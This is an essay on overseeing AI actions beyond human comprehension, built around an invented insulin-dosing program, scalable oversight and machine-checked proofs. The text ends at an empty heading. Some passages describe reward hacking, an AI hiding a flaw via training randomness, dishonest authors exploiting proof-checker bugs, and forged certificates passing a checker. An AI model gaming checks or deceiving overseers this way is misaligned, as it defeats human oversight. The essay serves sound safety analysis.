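# Whether oversight can work when the overseen action is beyond human comprehension

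## What it means to oversee an action one cannot follow

To oversee an action is to decide whether to approve, reward, correct or stop it. Pharmacists oversee prescriptions, company boards oversee mergers, and AI researchers oversee the systems they train when they score those systems' answers. The overseer can be a person or another system. Often the overseer knows about as much as the one who acts. When the overseer knows much less, there is an expertise gap, and sometimes the gap is so wide that the overseer cannot follow how the action works at all. Patients are in that position with surgeons, and most clients with their lawyers. AI systems raise a harder version of the problem because some of what they produce may be beyond every human's comprehension, not just the overseer's.

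Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight of AI into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means comparing a system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a legal standard or an expected error rate. Intervening means correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case or retraining the system. Oversight can happen in real time, as when a radiologist corrects one AI-written report, or at the level of the whole system, as when a designer watches for errors that emerge gradually across thousands of scans. In both cases, they say, the overseer needs control, meaning the power to change what happens, and enough understanding to recognise when to use it.

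An organisation can easily give someone control over an AI system's actions without ensuring that they understand those actions. Lumbroso (2026) points out in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that a person who understands nothing about a system's output can still satisfy a rule that asks only for a yes or a no. Several AI coding tools ask users to allow or deny a command when they have no realistic way to work out, in the time they have, what it will do. Lumbroso accepts short approvals, since a one-word yes can follow real deliberation, but objects to approving an output whose grounds nobody could retrieve. A weaker requirement is enough as a starting point. The overseer's verdict must depend on how good the action is, which rules out anyone who would have approved whatever they were shown.

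### An insulin program nobody can explain

The running example is a hospital that uses a computer program to set insulin doses for intensive care patients. An AI system rewrites the program, and the new rules do better than the old ones on past patient records. Clinicians and engineers can read every line, but none of them can work out why the rules work. The hospital's medication committee has to decide whether to switch the new version on.

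The case is invented, but it is close to real ones. *Computerized intensive insulin dosing can mitigate hypoglycemia and achieve tight glycemic control* describes a dosing calculator that two teaching hospitals used for 4,588 intensive-care patients in 2006 and 2007. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a dosing system on the records of 5,228 heart-surgery patients. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns to choose the actions that earn the highest numerical reward. Two senior intensive-care doctors then rated dosing plans for 20 patients without knowing who or what had written them, and rated the system's plans as equal to or better than those of senior specialists. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin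 Management Systems* reports a randomised trial of hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Patients on AI-recommended doses spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, against 73.6% for patients whose doses senior endocrinologists adjusted. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the AI system was not meaningfully worse, and it did.

Insulin dosing is a good test because too much and too little both do harm. After heart surgery, high blood glucose is linked to infections, kidney injury and death, and low glucose is also linked to worse outcomes. The usual target is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre. A good system may well choose different doses from doctors. In the cases where Desman and colleagues' system disagreed most with the treating clinicians, the clinicians had given 5.9 units on average and the system recommended 1.8, at glucose levels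 around 142. The researchers could at least show that the inputs with the most weight were ones a doctor would expect, above all recent glucose readings, but the committee in the invented case has no such evidence.

### Four things that go by the name of comprehension

Does the committee comprehend the new program? That depends on what one is asking.

It knows what the AI system did. Anyone can list the changed lines and calculate the dose the new rules give any patient. It does not know how this particular combination of rules holds glucose steady. It also does not know why the AI system chose these rules over others. The reason might be that they protect patients, or that they happen to score well on the old records. And it does not know what effects the rules will have once nurses are using them on a busy ward.

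Understanding how a system works is different from foreseeing what will happen when it is used, though people often confuse the two. Patients treated with the 2006 dosing calculator had 254 episodes of severe low glucose, and the most common contributing cause, in 170 of them, was late glucose measurement. An engineer who knew exactly how the calculator turned readings into doses could still have failed to foresee this, because the problem was when the ward took its measurements.

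A person can also understand how something works in some respects but not others. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) reviews the philosophical work on opaque computation, including two distinctions that help here. Creel distinguishes between knowing how an algorithm functions as a whole, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing how a particular run went, on which machine and with which data. The hospital's engineers have the code and the logs, but they don't know how the algorithm functions as a whole. Boge, writing on neural networks, separates how a network learns from what it has learned, and someone can know a good deal about the training method but little about what the network has learned.

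Some philosophers require more for understanding than any one of these. Catherine Elgin defines it as a commitment to a connected body of information that rests on fact, responds to evidence and supports non-trivial inference and perhaps action. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) adopt her definition in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* and apply it to people who must decide whether to deploy an AI system. They argue that these people have to understand the system in its setting, the case for its safety, the decision in front of them, and why the decision has been framed that way. They would judge a person's understanding by how well he or she can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. By that test comprehension comes in degrees, so a committee member might predict the program's doses very well but be unable to explain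 any of them.

### Where incomprehension comes from

When an overseer cannot follow an action, the remedy depends on the cause. Jenna Burrell set out three causes in a 2016 analysis of machine-learning systems that later writers still build on. Someone may have concealed the workings, or the observer may lack the technical training. The third cause, as *Data over dialogue* (2025) explains it, is a mismatch between human-scale reasoning and the mathematics of a system that optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) divides this mismatch into two problems. In the first, a reviewer with enough time could understand the material, but there is too much of it. The paper's example is the US Food and Drug Administration, with its more than 1,250 devices, where triage is a way to manage the shortage of reviewers but does not end it.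 In the second, a field's usual ways of verifying things have no counterpart for the new case.

An overseer may lack information, skill, time to review the sheer volume, or concepts that nobody yet has. The hospital could face any of these problems. If a vendor keeps the rules secret, the committee can demand to see them. If its members cannot read code, they can hire someone who can. If the program runs to half a million lines, they can add reviewers or read a sample. If they do all of that and still nobody can say why the rules work, they are missing an idea, and spending more money cannot guarantee that anyone will have it by a given date. The insulin example assumes this last situation.

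In practice, the volume of AI work will probably become a problem for overseers before its difficulty does. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the quantity of AI-written code to overwhelm human review long before AI systems produce work that experts could not understand.

These shortages are hard for the overseers themselves to tell apart. A committee that cannot follow the rules does not know whether a better engineer could. The AI system may also have fitted the rules to quirks of the old records, in which case they contain no deeper logic for anyone to find. The committee's failure to understand the rules therefore does not show whether they are brilliant or worthless.

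### Move 37

The best-known case of a baffling machine action that turned out well comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, won a match in Seoul 4–1 against Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game looked so odd that professional commentators took it for a mistake. Google estimated that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. DeepMind's co-founder, Hassabis (2026), recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win.

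Everyone could see where AlphaGo had placed a stone, but nobody watching could say how the move worked or what it would lead to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) explain in *MONA* that it was still safe to let AlphaGo play because "the reward in Go is perfectly specified". The rules determine who has won, and winning was all that anyone wanted from AlphaGo, so there was no gap between what the training rewarded and what the designers meant. A strange move might be brilliant or a mistake, but it could not be reward hacking, which is scoring points in a way the designers would have rejected had they understood it. The result was also easy to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) observe in *AI safety via debate* that nobody can judge a move by AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, without being roughly as strong as it is, but that even a novice can see which side has the higher score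 at the end. It also helped that mistakes were harmless, since losing a game of Go injures nobody.

None of this made each move a good one. In the fourth game, Lee played a surprising 78th move, and AlphaGo replied with what Hassabis called a mistake (WGBH, *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer*, 2016). AlphaGo lost that game. The same program, with the same flawless reward, had produced both the masterstroke and this mistake. The final score is some evidence about single moves, but it can't settle whether each one was good, since a strong player can win despite a poor move.

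The hospital has no such scoreboard. Time between 70 and 180 is a useful measure, but the hospital's goal is for patients to recover, which is different. Farquhar and colleagues say that when a reward may be wrong in this way, an incomprehensible strategy may be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that has led to unfamiliar situations where the reward no longer tracks what anybody cares about. They don't think one can assume, in general, that people will notice they are in this situation or be able to tell which kind of strategy it is.

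### The sceptical argument

There is a short argument that the committee's task is hopeless:

1. To oversee an action, an overseer must be able to tell good actions from bad ones.
2. To tell good actions from bad ones, the overseer must understand them.
3. Some actions of advanced AI systems are beyond human understanding.
4. So nobody can oversee those actions.

The argument is valid as long as "understand" means the same thing throughout, and the first premise is close to a definition. An overseer could refuse everything unfamiliar, but that would block excellent programs along with harmful ones, without telling them apart. Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method that is a refined version of this policy. It rewards an AI system only for plans whose value the overseer can foresee, which removes the incentive to learn opaque ones. They acknowledge that the system will also fail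 to learn incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good. The method avoids the third premise but does not refute the argument.

It seems safe to grant the third premise in a limited form, that people will not understand some actions by the time they have to decide on them. They may understand these actions later, as players came to see the point of Move 37. But the committee has to vote this month, and an explanation that arrives in ten years will not help it do so.

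That leaves the second premise, which many people find obvious. Bodkin and colleagues write that approval of AI-written output without comprehension "is meaningless". *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that people could gradually get used to consequential decisions whose real logic is inaccessible to those who are supposed to govern them. This view plainly has some merit. If a doctor cannot say why a dose is right, we naturally wonder how the doctor could know that it is.

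Doboszewski and Elder argue that, at least for scientific methods, people can trust a method without understanding how it works. The standard example in the philosophy of experiment is the microscope, which people can come to trust without knowing how it works. They draw on computational reliabilism, the view that researchers may believe an algorithm's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, whatever goes on inside. Their test case is the imaging of black holes, where astronomers cannot visit the object to check the picture. They argue that even there one can establish that an opaque machine-learning method is reliable, but that astronomers should trust such methods only where other methods provide independent checks on the results. They also find that a poor understanding of the simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy limits what astronomers can infer,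 so they do not regard opacity as harmless in general.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "understand" means. The third premise is most plausible if it means knowing how an action works, while the second is most plausible if it means knowing what the action will cause, because someone with no idea of a dosing program's effects should not approve it. If the meaning shifts between the two premises, the conclusion does not follow. A sceptic can reasonably reply that we usually predict what a thing will do by knowing how it works. Without that knowledge, the committee has only a track record, which is evidence about patients like those already treated. The next patient may differ in a way that matters, and if nobody understands the program, the committee cannot tell in advance which differences matter.

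So the second premise depends on whether there are other ways to learn enough about an action to judge it. The clearest candidate is a machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies every step. Other candidates depend more on conditions in the world or on the people involved. The premise is tested against each candidate below.

### Scalable oversight and four ways to attempt it

Research on how to oversee actions that humans cannot follow is called scalable oversight, a term that has had two meanings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used it for the problem of getting safe behaviour from a system when the true measure of success is impractical to evaluate often. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The true measure is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designers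 rely on a signal that is easier to check, such as visible dirt, and the robot can satisfy it by hiding the mess. The overseer is able to judge the work but lacks the time to inspect every result.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, instead define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills relevant to the task at hand. This section uses the term in that sense from here on. Extra hours may not help with this problem. Irving and colleagues had already sorted tasks by this kind of difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They can't perform others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, but can judge them when they see them. In a third group, which includes the insulin program, people can't judge even the result without help, because it is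 too hard to understand or its flaw is too subtle. Scalable oversight remains mostly a research programme. Bodkin and colleagues, writing in October 2026, found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

Outcome-based evaluation scores an action by whether its result meets a target fixed in advance. For the hospital, the target might be the share of time that patients' blood glucose stays between 70 and 180. A consequence audit is an independent examination, after the action, of its effects, including those nobody had specified. The two are easy to confuse because both are based on what happened, but outcome-based evaluation covers only the result that someone chose beforehand to measure.

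Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that earns its full reward for moving a box across a room, even though it breaks a vase on the way. The designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but they may not be able to list everything else in the room that the robot should not damage. In the hospital, time in range might rise while the new rules call for so many extra blood tests that nurses reach other patients late. The outcome score would not register the delays. An auditor might notice them, but only if they thought to check on patients who were not on insulin.

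Process supervision judges or rewards each step of the work instead of only its result. Ought (2022), a research organisation that favoured this approach, illustrated the difference with an AI that advises on business decisions. An adviser trained on eventual returns learns to pick actions that look good in hindsight, while one trained to imitate choices that a well-equipped human supervisor would endorse beforehand learns to pick actions that look good in foresight. For the insulin program, reviewers would assess each change to the rules together with the reason for it. This can work only if they understand the individual steps even though they don't understand the whole.

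Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim before a weaker judge, usually a person, who decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One system might defend the new dosing rules while its opponent searches for a patient they would harm. The committee would then judge an argument about that patient, which it may be able to do even if it cannot follow the program. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate with step-by-step supervision and concludes that it is too early to rank them for AI systems working in the real world, partly because open-ended tasks often lack the checkable intermediate answers that mathematics provides.

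## Checking a result without understanding how it was reached

The number 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. A person can find them by hand by trying to divide 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 22 primes fail, and the next, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Checking the answer takes only one multiplication, 83 by 97. The pair of numbers is a certificate, which is extra evidence that comes with a result and lets someone check it without redoing or understanding the work.

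The checker does not need to know how anyone found the factors. One quick way is to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 minus 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Someone who has never seen that trick can check the answer as well as someone who has, even if the answer was a lucky guess. So at least some results are exceptions to the sceptical argument's second premise, that nobody can tell good from bad without understanding. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a larger example, the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can confirm the factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difficulty.

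A certificate covers only one claim. The pair 83 and 97 proves that 8,051 is not prime, because their product is 8,051. No pair of factors can prove that 8,053 is prime, though more elaborate certificates for primes do exist. The hospital committee has a similar difficulty with its insulin program. A single patient for whom the new rules recommend an obvious overdose would prove the rules unsafe. The committee wants to know that there is no such patient, and no list of patients who did well can prove that.

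### Is checking easier than doing?

Some researchers think checking is easier than doing in almost every field, and have based plans for safe AI on that idea. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022), who then led such research at OpenAI, proposed that AI systems should do most of the research on making AI safe while people concentrate on judging it. He gave examples from many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. He also estimated that a typical paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to produce and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

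The conference figures are weaker evidence than they look, since reviewers can agree with one another and all be wrong. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, cites work by Löwe showing that agreement between referees cannot reveal whether they judge correctness reliably. Leike himself listed exceptions, such as that writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. He also warned that work by someone trying to fool the checker may be much harder to evaluate. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in another model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it.

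In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano made the stronger claim that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He offered this as a summary of practical experience and did not argue for it at length. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that people cannot check the plans of a system much more capable than they are. Yudkowsky reasoned that such a system is useful because it knows things about the world that people don't, and its plans will rely on that knowledge. If people can foresee everything a plan will do, the system that wrote it must be weaker than they are in that field. In his example, someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not see why the air would come out cold, because the design depends on physics that nobody then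 knew.

The illustration also slightly supports Christiano's view, because the thirteenth-century reader could build the machine and feel the cold air. But that tests the result, and it requires switching the machine on first, which is fine for an air conditioner but could be disastrous for something dangerous.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, says his best guess is that he and Christiano differ over how easy checking is. One of his arguments concerns the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe. It roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. Leike cites this as evidence that checking is easier than doing. Wentworth points out that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture therefore means that checking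 is easier than doing among problems where checking is easy, which he finds much less impressive.

He also gives a counterexample, a task that is trivial to do but impossible to check in general. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it stops.

A good reply to this is that the person who asked for the program can reject any whose behaviour is not obvious, or insist on a proof, which puts the burden on the writer. This works well if the writer is honest, but a dishonest one will look for a program that appears certain to stop but doesn't. Ordinary software has a similar problem. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* observes that a site like Instagram took engineers years to write, while anyone can quickly check that it works. Checking that it has no security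 holes is far harder, because the checker has to rule out every way of attacking it. However, someone who finds a hole can usually demonstrate it, which is part of the reasoning behind debate, covered in a later section.

Neither side's position seems right in general. How hard a claim is to check depends on what it claims and on whether its author is trying to mislead. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* similarly treats some kinds of safety research as easier to evaluate than others.

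### A short certificate and a very long one

In 2026, mathematicians working with AI produced two celebrated results that others could check before understanding them. One is a few lines long, and the other was originally 17 million lines long.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can always be undone locally. The conjecture was that a single polynomial map then undoes it everywhere. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample that he had found with the company's AI model Claude Fable.

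To check the counterexample, one calculates the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then shows that the map has no inverse, for instance by finding two inputs that give the same output. *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of code for this. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) describes the counterexample as extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently confirmed it in Isabelle, a program for checking proofs, in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

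The AI system did not explain where the map came from. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, later found simple properties that explain which terms appear in it, but could not explain the numbers in front of those terms. The counterexample's correctness does not depend on these explanations.

Four months later Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that every zero has real part ½, apart from well-understood exceptions at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Fukui recounts that Alpöge published a four-page note, which does not contain the proof, and 175,187 computer files containing 17,374,215 lines. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, and no human had read the whole proof.

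The files are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file states a theorem and gives a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Mathematicians had turned to programs like this partly because human referees could not fully check the longest proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. The proof came with three gigabytes of computation, and after years of work the referees said only that they were "99% certain" it was correct. Hales's project to check it by machine finished in 2014.

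Such a program also catches failed proofs. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a 60-page proof that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought the proof was almost certainly wrong but didn't know where the error was, and suggested putting it into Lean. To do so, Fukui had to write out a claim he had skipped in the manuscript, and he saw that he had never proved it.

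### Four checks on 17 million lines

The day after Alpöge's release, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established. They took the list from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted on his blog, Xena, eight days before the release.

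They first checked that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is about one line long and was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it long before there was a proof. During that examination, Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version depended on the value Lean assigns to the zeta function at the one point where mathematicians leave it undefined. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false merely because of the value Lean had assigned. According to Fukui, two other mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point.

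The next step was to compile the code, which means having Lean process every file without errors. Dozens of people did this on their own machines. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled.

The communities then checked that the code proves that statement, not a similar one. They wrote a separate file containing the hypothesis and importing only Mathlib, and compared it with Alpöge's theorem using two independent tools, comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche. Both found an exact match. Since one can "prove" anything by adding an axiom that assumes it, Sutherland also listed the axioms behind the final theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones.

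The last check was on the proof itself. People exported it as about 62 gigabytes of plain data, so that no malicious code in the source files could interfere, and ran it through several checkers. Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate program written in Rust, after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche, after just over three minutes on 64. Another checker, lean4lean, passed every compiled file, though five needed a higher step limit. Older copies of con-leche and a companion called con-ron had stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof, because they did not support one kind of definition in it, but the communities list both among the programs that had checked it by the next day.

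None of these people had to follow the argument, but they did have to understand the question and have good reason to trust the checkers. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, shows that two short files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 support it. The insulin committee would be better off if it had only a page to understand and a machine could check the rest.

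### When the statement is wrong

Buzzard's post includes a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. His version looks right, but it lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is a meaningful statement.

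That slip would do little damage, since anyone who tried to prove the false statement would fail. A more worrying slip turns a hard problem into an easy statement that happens to be true. Every checker would then correctly accept the proof, even though it doesn't solve the original problem.

Buzzard was writing about 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, which together claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. He counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI was not being deceptive, and Buzzard stresses that it never claimed the code covered everything. But a reader who knew only that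 a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily conclude, wrongly, that the code verified its main theorem.

Mismatches also occur when people try to translate a whole paper faithfully. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that uses AI agents to turn research papers into Lean. Four experts, two per paper, compared its output with 20 original papers and judged 473 of 494 statements faithful. The other 21 were in code that Lean had accepted in full, with no gaps in the proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) discusses a subtler case from OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Critics of that work argue that one step in the written proof needs four extra derivatives, while the formal result behind it uses five. They add that this does not settle whether the written proof is correct.

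The best protection is a statement short enough to read, in terms that experts have already examined. The Riemann hypothesis had both advantages, but the classification of finite simple groups, another enormous theorem, has neither. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification in 2026, and Buzzard reports that its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He says that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, which is uncomfortable because the proof's value depends on the statement being right.

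The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton doubt that the work of checking definitions ever ends. They have been sceptical of formal verification since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to accept a theorem through a social process of reading, criticism and use. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives the example of Euler's formula for solid shapes with flat faces, which states that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. The formula holds for a cube, but the result is 0 for a solid picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Euler had no definition that excluded such shapes, and mathematicians needed about another century of argument to produce one. DeMillo and Lipton think that having a machine check the proof cannot replace that argument.

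They are right that a machine cannot settle what people meant, but the amount of work this leaves for people varies a great deal. For a problem studied since 1859, mathematicians had done nearly all of that work before the proof arrived. For a new result whose author also wrote the formal statement, all of it may remain to be done, and Fukui sensibly recommends more scrutiny in such cases.

### When the checker is wrong

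The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds one when it is odd. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false AI-generated "disproof" of the conjecture, an episode that DeMillo and Lipton emphasize. A checker that accepts one contradiction can be led to accept anything, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

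On 28 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a bug that had let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, 2026). DeMillo and Lipton write that nanoda missed such errors too, because it shares blind spots with Lean's kernel. According to the release note, however, nanoda did not have this bug. It had an unrelated one, since fixed, and the bug's discoverer, Ramana Kumar, showed that a single proof could exploit both.

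Two proof checkers with different bugs will rarely make the same mistake by accident, so a second checker protects very well against honest error. It protects less well against an author who knows both bugs and writes a proof that exploits them together.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says that people had begun to worry that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug in a proof checker than to write the proof it had been asked for. He had not seen an agent do this without instructions, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. But AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and in 2026 they found a burst of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. By December, a public collection for comparing checkers contained 36 of them.

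DeMillo and Lipton would ask who checks the proof about the checker, and then who checks the compiler and the computer it runs on. In principle this regress never ends, and even the proof behind con-leche assumes that ordinary set theory is sound. But the regress also applies to human referees, who have no proof of their own reliability. The practical question is how likely it is that all these safeguards failed together on the Riemann proof. A joint failure is very hard to believe, because so many separate programs agree and two of them have been proved sound.

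A checker's bugs matter more when its verdict immediately triggers an action. The Linux operating system lets users load small programs into its core, where a bad one could do serious harm. In one scheme, each program comes with a proof certificate, which a checker inside Linux examines before the program can load. *Keel* (2026) presents a new checker for these certificates. While building it, the team found 13 bugs in the existing checker, including a rule that let through a false equation. They also found that it had left 7.2% of the steps in its test certificates unchecked. Linux accepted the team's forged certificates with the old checker and rejected them with the new one.

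### How much of the difficulty was length?

On 25 November 2026, five days after the first release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version of the Riemann proof that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines of code. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new version takes an hour or two on a fairly ordinary computer. Six kernels had accepted the new version by 26 November.

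The short version had to be a rewrite, because deleting unused material could not have shortened the original enough. Volunteers had already tried removing everything that the final theorems did not use, but this saved only about 8%, and the result would not compile. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) notes that the short version's release notice also describes it as a rewrite. Alpöge had also made the original longer than necessary. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as admitting that he found big numbers funny and that most of the length was probably unnecessary.

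The proof was therefore unreadable in good part because of its length, which reflects a shortage of reviewing time and not necessarily of ideas. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that this is common. He proposes measuring how comprehensible a proof is partly by its length, excluding anything already in a shared library. A proof that uses familiar concepts is shorter, while an AI system that never introduces a useful definition will repeat itself at great length. Jay's figures fit this suggestion. The final argument took up only 6.6% of the original, and the rest built the tools for it, many of them established theory that Mathlib lacked.

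Length is not the only obstacle to understanding, though. The Jacobian counterexample is tiny, but its coefficients still have no explanation. Even the shortened Riemann proof would fill up to 1,300 pages, by Jay's rough conversion. Fukui mentions a 265-page guide by another mathematician that reduces the central step to thirteen assumptions but does not prove them. Anthropic also released a longer edition for readers, with about 300,000 lines of code and many explanatory notes. An overseer who receives something unreadable should probably ask for a shorter version before concluding that humans can't understand it.

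### What a proof is for

DeMillo and Lipton grant, for the sake of argument, that the statement is right and every checker is sound. Their response is "So what?" Mathematicians value proofs because they can use the ideas elsewhere. A proof that nobody can read offers no such ideas, and DeMillo and Lipton say it does not function as a proof at all. They were writing about OpenAI's 722 papers, but the point also applies to the original Riemann files.

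The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede take a similar view in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They think proofs should be intelligible, that mathematicians should be able to share them, and that they should give people insight. Readers of a traditional proof can also, in principle, go through it themselves, so they do not have to take anyone's word for the theorem. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because several programs accepted the proof has to rely on those programs. Friedman (2026), in *Human skepticism and formal verification*, believes results that people have verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

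DeMillo and Lipton's worries about definitions and buggy checkers are about truth. If they are right in a given case, the theorem may be false or may not be the one people wanted. Their complaint about usefulness, and most of De Toffoli and Duede's case, is about what mathematics is for, and someone could accept all of it and still be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

An overseer mostly needs the truth. If the hospital had a sound proof that its program was safe, the committee could approve it without learning anything about insulin, and patients would be no worse off. The appeal to authority is not much of an objection either, provided the authority is reliable and others can test it, much as people accept the result of a pregnancy test.

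But understanding also lets people see when a proof no longer applies. If the hospital begins to use a new kind of insulin, a proof about the old kind may be worthless, and someone who knew why the rules worked would be more likely to notice. Fukui similarly argues that in mathematics, nobody can apply a method to the next problem until someone understands it. Three days after the certification, three mathematicians proposed a joint project whose goals include a version of the Riemann proof that people can read.

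### Actions with nothing to prove

Some useful properties of the insulin program are easy to state, such as that it never recommends more than a certain dose at once, or that it never raises the dose when the last glucose reading was below 70. A machine could check a proof of either property even if nobody understood how the program's rules work, and the committee should certainly ask for such a proof. The certificates in Linux are of this kind. They help show that a program will not do certain dangerous things, but they don't show whether it is useful.

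The committee mainly wants to know whether patients will do better, which is much harder to state formally. Someone would have to describe mathematically how a sick person's body responds to insulin, how that differs between patients, and what nurses do on a busy night. A proof would then show that the program works for the patients in the description. If the description were wrong, real patients might come to harm even though the proof was valid. Writing the description could also easily take more work than writing the program. Fukui, who has first-hand knowledge of medicine, limits his argument for machine checking in the same way. He says that whether a medical claim is correct depends on data, measurement and the world, and that no machine can decide whether a clinical judgement was wise.

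Most decisions that people would like to hand to AI systems have no agreed formal standard of correctness. No one has agreed on a formal definition of a good merger, a fair sentence or a safe drug. People can often prove a related claim, and are tempted to treat it as the one they wanted to prove. An engineer could have proved that the dosing calculator of 2006 did its arithmetic perfectly, but the wards would still have measured glucose late.

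## Judging by outcomes

Nobody can prove that the insulin program will help patients, but the hospital could use it on some of them and see how they do, which is called outcome-based evaluation. If the program meets the committee's target, that is a reason to approve it even though nobody knows why its rules work.

A successful trial is a good reason to trust the program only under four conditions. The hospital must be able to measure something close to what it wants. The trial must include enough patients to separate a real difference from luck and to reveal rare disasters. Later patients must resemble those in the trial. The program must have no way to improve the measurement except by helping the patients.

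### Treatments nobody can explain

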